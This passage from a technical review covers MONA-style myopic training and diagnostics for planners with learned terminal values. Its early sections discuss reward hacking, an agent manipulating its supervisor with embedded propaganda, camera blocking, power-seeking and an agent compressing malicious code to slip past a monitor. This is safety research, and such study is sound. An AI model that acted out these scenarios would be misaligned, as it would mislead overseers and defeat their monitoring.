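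In Camera Dropbox, suppose the overseer's approval equalled the value of the best policy for the reward the agent actually receives, which counts both boxes. By the paper's result on ideal approval, a one-step agent would then learn to block the camera. The short horizon prevents this only because the actual approval leaves out the value of the second box.

Ngo also doubted that one-step training would stop an agent from manipulating its supervisor. He imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda for AI. The supervisor has to predict the rest of the book to judge the first paragraph, and a detailed enough prediction would include the propaganda, which could influence the supervisor. A vaguer prediction would avoid this, but Ngo thought it wouldn't be enough to supervise a task like building a rocket, where the supervisor must know months ahead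 which bolts will be needed.

Rohin Shah, later one of MONA's authors, accepted that perfect approval could be turned into perfect reward, but said the two differ when they contain errors. A small error in a reward can make a catastrophic plan the best one, because money, power and protection from being switched off help with almost any long-term goal. A small error in approval is less likely to do this, he argued, because a person would have to approve of the steps towards catastrophe. He gave the example of an agent that learned to drive a racing boat in circles because this earned points, even though a person judging its actions wouldn't have approved.

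Ngo answered that a person who noticed the circling could just as well have given it a low reward. A fair comparison must assume that both supervisors are equally able to notice problems. A supervisor who approves of whatever should lead to collecting more berries will favour gaining power if power would lead to more berries. Shah said the supervisor would disapprove if they saw the agent trying to take over the world, and that people are better at judging actions than at assigning rewards.

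Shah and Ngo largely agreed on what this implied. Shah thought people could judge actions in ways other than estimating the consequences, especially if the overseer was more capable than the agent, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Ngo doubted that this would be enough to train an agent to find new strategies. He argued that outcomes are much easier to judge because the supervisor can wait and see what happens. An email that is hard to judge when the agent sends it may be easy once the reply arrives.

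Approval protects better when the overseer's errors are independent. If a harmful plan takes ten steps and the overseer has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving each one, the chance of approving the whole plan is one in ten billion when the errors are independent, but 10 percent when a single misunderstanding makes all ten steps look good. Shah's claim is most convincing in the first case, but an overseer who judges every step by the same prediction of the future is closer to the second. Even a small mistake can do lasting harm if it recurs at every step, as in the waiting problem.

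The experiments support Shah on one point and Ngo on another. In the test-writing task, the agent improved even though the rating left out the tests' long-run effect, as Shah would expect, but the task had only two steps. In Camera Dropbox, the approval that worked best was a long-run value function, which fits Ngo's view.

### Short-sighted training and long-term thinking

Ngo and Shah agreed that short-sighted training needn't produce short-sighted thinking. If an overseer approves of actions with good long-run effects, an agent can earn more approval by working out those effects, and training will favour agents that do. Shah said he didn't see short-sighted thinking as a major benefit of the method.

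Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge the concern and credit it largely to Ngo. An agent might reason about its situation and choose an action that commits its later self to some goal of its own, even though training never rewarded this. Its goals needn't match the approval it was trained on, just as Byrnes's value function needn't match the rewards. Farquhar et al. don't think this is bound to happen, but they say MONA can't rule it out.

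In a 2025 discussion of a related question, Shah pointed out that even ordinary training rewards an AI system for what it does over a limited period, so secretly seeking power should appeal to the system only if it brings reward within that period. Byrnes thought this limit wouldn't hold for the kind of agent he expects, because it doesn't hold for people. His ten-year-old has a thirty-year career plan, which is longer than the child has been alive. Shah agreed that long-term desires could arise by accident, and gave this as a reason for wanting MONA. But he thought Byrnes's argument showed only that the problem might occur, and Byrnes accepted that.

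### What the overseer can't foresee

MONA acknowledges that an agent trained with its method will nearly always earn less measured reward than one trained to maximise the total. Its example is the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer judging it in advance would probably have disapproved, so the move would have been hard to teach with MONA.

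A MONA agent can still do better than its overseer. It may work faster, or think of a plan that the overseer wouldn't have found but can recognise as good once the agent explains it. But it loses plans that work for reasons the overseer can't follow. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is only a rough measure of what people want, some of those plans will be reward hacks, and the overseer can't distinguish them from the good plans.

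The size of a step matters too, because MONA does nothing about hacks that fit inside a single step. In the test-writing task, for example, the agent sometimes wrote code that checked for each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to use the largest step that an overseer can judge accurately. That step may be very small for an agent much more capable than people.

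MONA's developers thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. They expected this to change as agents became more capable, because ordinary training can teach an agent to get past the monitor. For example, an agent rewarded for making money might start sending malicious code, then learn to compress the code so that a scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra approval unless the overseer thought compression made the action more useful.

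## How can one tell that the terminal value is at fault?

The simulated truck drove worse when it planned five steps ahead instead of three, and the study's results don't show whether the value network, the predictions or the search was responsible. Each would need a different fix, so a designer needs tests that change one part of the planner and keep the rest the same.

### Rule out the stage reward and the search

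The designer can start by comparing the total stage reward that the planner's behaviour earns over a full run with the total earned by a plan known to work, such as a demonstration. If the planner's behaviour earns more, the stage reward is at fault, and a more accurate V̂ would make things worse. In Camera Dropbox, for example, blocking the camera earned 1.75 and the intended behaviour earned 0.90.

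If the good behaviour earns more reward than the planner's behaviour, the designer scores the good plan with the planner's own objective. If the good plan beats every plan the search tried, the search missed it. If it scores worse than the chosen plan, the designer runs both plans in a simulator and scores the states they actually reach. If the good plan now ranks higher, the model's predictions misled the planner; otherwise, V̂ is probably at fault.

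Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, ran these checks on planners that score only the distance from the predicted last state to a goal image. In 17 of 20 failures at pushing a block, the demonstration scored better than all 900 recorded candidates, so the search was at fault. On a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the demonstration never scored better than the planner's candidates, but the terminal cost was sound there too. It ranked a success above a failure 94 percent of the time when applied to the images the arm actually reached, but only 54 percent of the time, little better than chance, when applied to predicted images.

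A search failure on this test doesn't guarantee that a larger search will succeed. The tasks were also short enough for one plan to reach the goal, so the results provide little evidence about a V̂ that must account for a long future after the plan ends.

### Swap the terminal value

The designer can test the terminal value V̂ by replacing it with zero, a rollout or values computed from long simulations, while keeping the model, horizon, search, stage reward and starting states fixed. If behaviour improves, V̂ was at fault. If nothing changes, V̂ probably doesn't determine the action. If behaviour gets worse, V̂ is better than its replacement, but it may still be poor.

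The swap should happen after training, because a planner that collects its own data will collect different data with a different V̂, and that changes the learned model too. Sikchi and colleagues found that a simulated radio-controlled car learned to drift round a circle with a terminal value, while similar planners without one never did. This result shows the benefit of training with a terminal value, but not how much of that benefit comes from better scoring when the planner chooses an action.

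Designers can swap the model in the same way. *IMWM* (2026) replaced a learned predictor with the true dynamics and kept the cost and search budget. The planner barely improved, and on one task it did worse, so the predictor was not the main cause of the failures. *IMWM* attributes the remaining failures to search, but a distance cost can also fail with exact dynamics, as it did in Sakib and colleagues' robot-arm tests.

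### Vary the horizon

One test is to change H while keeping V̂ and everything else fixed. If planning a few more steps ahead improves behaviour, V̂ was probably wrong or missing something that the extra steps now simulate. In the waiting example with V̂ = 12, waiting scores 10.8 at H = 1 and 9.72 at H = 2, while finishing scores 10, so the agent waits at H = 1 and finishes at H = 2.

Running the test with and without V̂ helps show whether V̂ is at fault. In *Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control* (2021), Bøhn, Gros and colleagues did this for a balancing pendulum and a vehicle avoiding obstacles. The learned value helped most near the shortest horizon at which the controller could do the task, and less at long horizons.

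A decline at longer horizons is harder to interpret, because a longer plan adds model error and is harder to search. The designer can repeat the test with an exact simulator to remove model error, then increase the number of candidate plans at the same horizon. If more candidates help, the search was too small. If they make behaviour worse, the search is finding states that V̂ overrates.

### Compare predicted and realised returns

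For a few hundred decisions, the designer records V̂ at the predicted end of the chosen plan, carries out the whole plan in a simulator, and records V̂ at the state actually reached. The planner then continues from that state, and the designer adds up the discounted rewards from there. If the two values are 12 and 11.5 and the rewards total 4, the model accounts for 0.5 of the error and V̂ for 7.5.

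The designer then repeats the comparison from randomly drawn states, because the chosen end states are a biased sample:

| Average error at random states | Average error at chosen end states | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| about 0 | about 0 | no general overestimate |
| about 0 | well above 0 | the search selects states that V̂ overrates |
| well above 0 | the same | a shared error, harmless if all plans have the same length |
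| well below 0 | about 0 | V̂ underrates states that the planner avoids |

The last row describes the agent that grabs when V̂ = 0. Its estimate is correct for the state it chooses but 9 too low for the state it rejects, so testing only chosen states would miss the error.

The realised return must come from running the planner, as in Chang and colleagues' measurements, not from running its policy network alone. The option the planner chooses can be overrated and still be the best one available.

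*EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) scored the same plans in three ways: with one model and one value network, with the average of several, and in a simulator. Plans chosen using the single pair scored very well by that pair's estimate, but in the simulator they were often worse than the policy network's action. The simulator score still used the learned value at the end of the plan, so this test would miss an error shared by all the value networks.

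The largest part of a world model's prediction error isn't always the most useful part to correct. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, divided each model's error into a part shared by all candidate plans and a part that differed between them. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, yet in six of those 14, correcting only the smaller part gave a better ranking of the plans. In a separate test that carried out the chosen actions, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks. A shared shift in predicted states can change the ranking because it alters some plans' distances to the goal more than others.

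### Add a constant or rescale

If adding the same number to V̂ everywhere changes a decision, the planner is comparing plans that end early with plans that continue, or its search depends on ratios between values. In the waiting example, subtracting 1 from V̂ lowers the score of waiting to 9.9, so the agent finishes instead.

Multiplying V̂ by a constant changes how much weight the future gets relative to the simulated rewards. If doubling V̂ improves behaviour, it may be too flat, perhaps because its training used a lower discount factor. But doubling V̂ leads to exactly the same choices as halving every stage reward, so this test can't show which of the two has the wrong scale.

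### Check whether the reward keeps receding

A plan's score is a prediction of the total reward from now on. If the agent collects nothing on the next step, the new plan's score should rise by a factor of 1/γ, because the reward is one step closer. The designer can check this by discounting each new score back to the start and adding the rewards collected so far, a sum that stays constant if the predictions are accurate.

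The table compares the waiting agent, with H = 1 and V̂ = 12, to an agent that invests and has exact values:

| Steps taken | Waiting: new plan's score | Waiting: sum | Investing: new plan's score | Investing: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| 1 | 10.8 | 9.72 | 8.1 | 7.29 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 8.75 | 9 | 7.29 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 7.87 | 10 | 7.29 |
| 20 | 10.8 | 1.31 | 0 (already paid) | 7.29 |

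The warning sign is a score that stays at 10.8 while the agent collects nothing. A delay alone isn't enough, because both agents go three steps without a reward. The waiting agent's sum shrinks by a tenth at every step until the whole 10.8 is gone. V̂ must be at fault here, because the next state and reward were exactly as predicted. In other cases, the designer should first check those predictions, and check that the new search did at least as well as the rest of the old plan. If chance plays a part, the designer also needs to average the sums over many runs.

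Control engineers use a similar test for costs. Jahn and Pannek (2011), in *Stability of Constrained Adaptive Model Predictive Control Algorithms*, require

planned cost now ≥ planned cost at the next step + α × stage cost just paid,

with α between 0 and 1. The controller already computes all these numbers, so the check is cheap. For a controller with no terminal cost, passing at every step means that the total cost is at most 1/α times the optimum.

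In the doubling system with H = 2 and an error of 1, the planned cost stays at 3 while the controller incurs a cost of 2 per step, so the test fails for any positive α. With H = 3, the controller incurs a cost of 3.25 and its planned cost falls from 4 to 1. This gives α = 0.92 and guarantees a total cost within 8.3 percent of the optimum. The actual excess is 2.3 percent. Worthmann's formula, which can be applied before the controller runs, guaranteed stability only from a horizon of six steps.

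Some manoeuvres raise the planned cost temporarily. *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (2011) gives a version of the test that adds up the costs along the whole path, so earlier savings can offset a temporary rise. Neither version detects a missed opportunity. The agent that grabs passes both because its plan is worth 1 and it collects 1.

### Score by the mean minus a multiple of the spread

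If V̂ overrates unfamiliar states, a designer can train several value networks from different random starting weights and use

V̂(s) = mean − β × standard deviation

of their estimates. Suppose three networks value a familiar state at 9.8, 10 and 10.2, and an unfamiliar one at 8, 12 and 16. The means are 10 and 12, and the standard deviations are 0.2 and 4. With β = 1, the scores become 9.8 and 8, so the planner chooses the familiar state. If the unfamiliar state really is worth 12, the agent loses 2. A mistake that every network shares still goes uncorrected.

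Chang and colleagues take the lowest of ten estimates, which is about as cautious as setting β = 1.5 when the errors are normally distributed. They also tried 20 networks, which changed average scores by at most 0.05 on any benchmark. In control engineering, *GP--RL--MPC* adds a similar penalty, based on a statistical model's uncertainty, to its terminal cost.

*Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) subtracts up to half the standard deviation, using a larger fraction when the disagreement is unusually large. It applies this penalty when scoring plans but not to the training targets. Removing the penalty cut a simulated humanoid's score from 466 to 296 on a hurdles task and from 387 to 206 on a balancing task. With three training runs per version, these differences are only about 1.5 and 1.2 standard errors, so the evidence is weak. The method complements policy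 constraints, which reduce the same overestimates during training.

Evers and colleagues apply the penalty when they replan from old states to train the policy network. It helped on tasks that can end early, such as walking without falling, but not on the others. On one walking task, β = 10 did best among 0, 1, 3, 10 and 30. They measure spread as the estimated error of the mean over eight estimates, so β = 10 equals about 3.5 ordinary standard deviations. Also applying the penalty while acting brought no further gain on four tasks. Training took 47 minutes per 100,000 decisions, close to BMPC's 45, but only because they also cut the replanning budget to an eighth.

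### Choose the horizon to fit the state

A planner can reserve longer horizons for states where its terminal value is poor. Jahn and Pannek's controller plans with the current horizon and computes α. If α is too low, it lengthens the horizon and plans again, and if α is high enough, it tries a shorter one. The controller sometimes has to solve several planning problems in one step. Jahn and Pannek prove that it is stable under mild conditions, including an upper limit on the horizon. The two-wheeled robot that stops beside its goal would violate that limit, because the horizon it needs grows without bound as it approaches the goal.

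Bøhn and colleagues trained a small network to choose a horizon of 1 to 50 steps from the current state. Training penalised poor control, broken limits and computing time. In the obstacle task, a five-step planner stopped in front of large obstacles, while long plans relied on uncertain positions of distant ones. Compared with the best fixed horizon, the learned choice cut the total cost, including the computing penalty, by about 4 percent for the pendulum and 8 percent for the vehicle. Training needed only 10 and 25 minutes of data, respectively. However, the test used ten episodes per task, and the method has no stability guarantee.

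More recently, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Look Before Leap*, weigh uncertainty in the model against error in V̂. They draw several versions of a learned model, simulate k steps in each, add a terminal value, and take the first action of the best run. On three tasks, this beat looking either one step or 10k steps ahead. However, they choose one k for each task by trying several values, so the horizon doesn't adapt to the state. The planner also has to simulate separate runs for each model version, and because it picks the single best run, it can favour whichever version is too optimistic.

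### Keep a fallback controller

Adapting the horizon doesn't prevent every failure. *Horizon Adaptation for Nonlinear Model Predictive Controllers with guaranteed Degree of Suboptimality* (2011) warns that without terminal constraints a system can run into a dead end, where no action satisfies its limits. A safety filter guards against this. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) lists its parts as a fallback policy, a monitor and a rule for stepping in. One common version works as follows:

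1. Store a backup plan that ends in a safe set, where a simple controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely.
2. When the planner proposes an action, check whether a new backup plan would exist after it.
3. If so, carry out the action and store the new backup.
4. If not, carry out the next step of the old backup.

If the model is exact and the first backup exists, the system always has a safe way to continue. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) proves this step by step for a filter that finds its backups by random sampling.

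*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that the safe set can be small because the backup plan can steer the system into it from outside. In the doubling system with |u| limited to 1, the local controller is safe for errors up to 0.618. A one-step backup extends this range to 0.809, two steps to 0.905 and three to 0.952, close to the limit of 1 beyond which no controller can recover.

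Suppose the terminal weight is 0.5, so the planner lets the error grow by a third per step. From 0.6 the error grows to 0.8, and the next action would take it to 1.07. The filter blocks that action and pushes back at full strength, which returns the error to 0.6. The planner then raises it to 0.8 again, and the cycle repeats forever. The filter prevents a runaway error but doesn't correct the terminal cost. It also wouldn't stop the waiting agent, because waiting breaks no safety limit.

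Learned safe sets may be too inaccurate for the simple controller to stay inside them. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) analyses a controller that requires only one planned state to lie in the set. If that is the tenth state now, it will be the ninth after one step and the eighth after two. Whenever a new plan also ends in the set, the controller moves the requirement back to the plan's final state.

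The main computational burden is an extra optimisation at every step, which is much harder for nonlinear systems. A filter can also block good actions. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that these filters allow or block an action based only on whether the backup manoeuvre would be safe afterwards. A car might be able to drive through a gap safely but not stop in it, so a filter whose backup is to brake would keep the car out. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that a safe set computed for one arrangement of obstacles may be invalid for another, so a robot in a new place has to work out its safe set as it moves.
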